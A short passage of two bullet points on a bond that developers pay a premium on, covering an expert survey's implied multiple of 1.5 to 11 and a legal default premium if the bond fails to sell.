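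- **Survey:** An expert estimate collected before the sale implies a multiple between 1.5 and 11, the range on earlier bonds for pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks.
- **Failed sales:** The law already sets the premium that developers will pay if nobody buys the bond.
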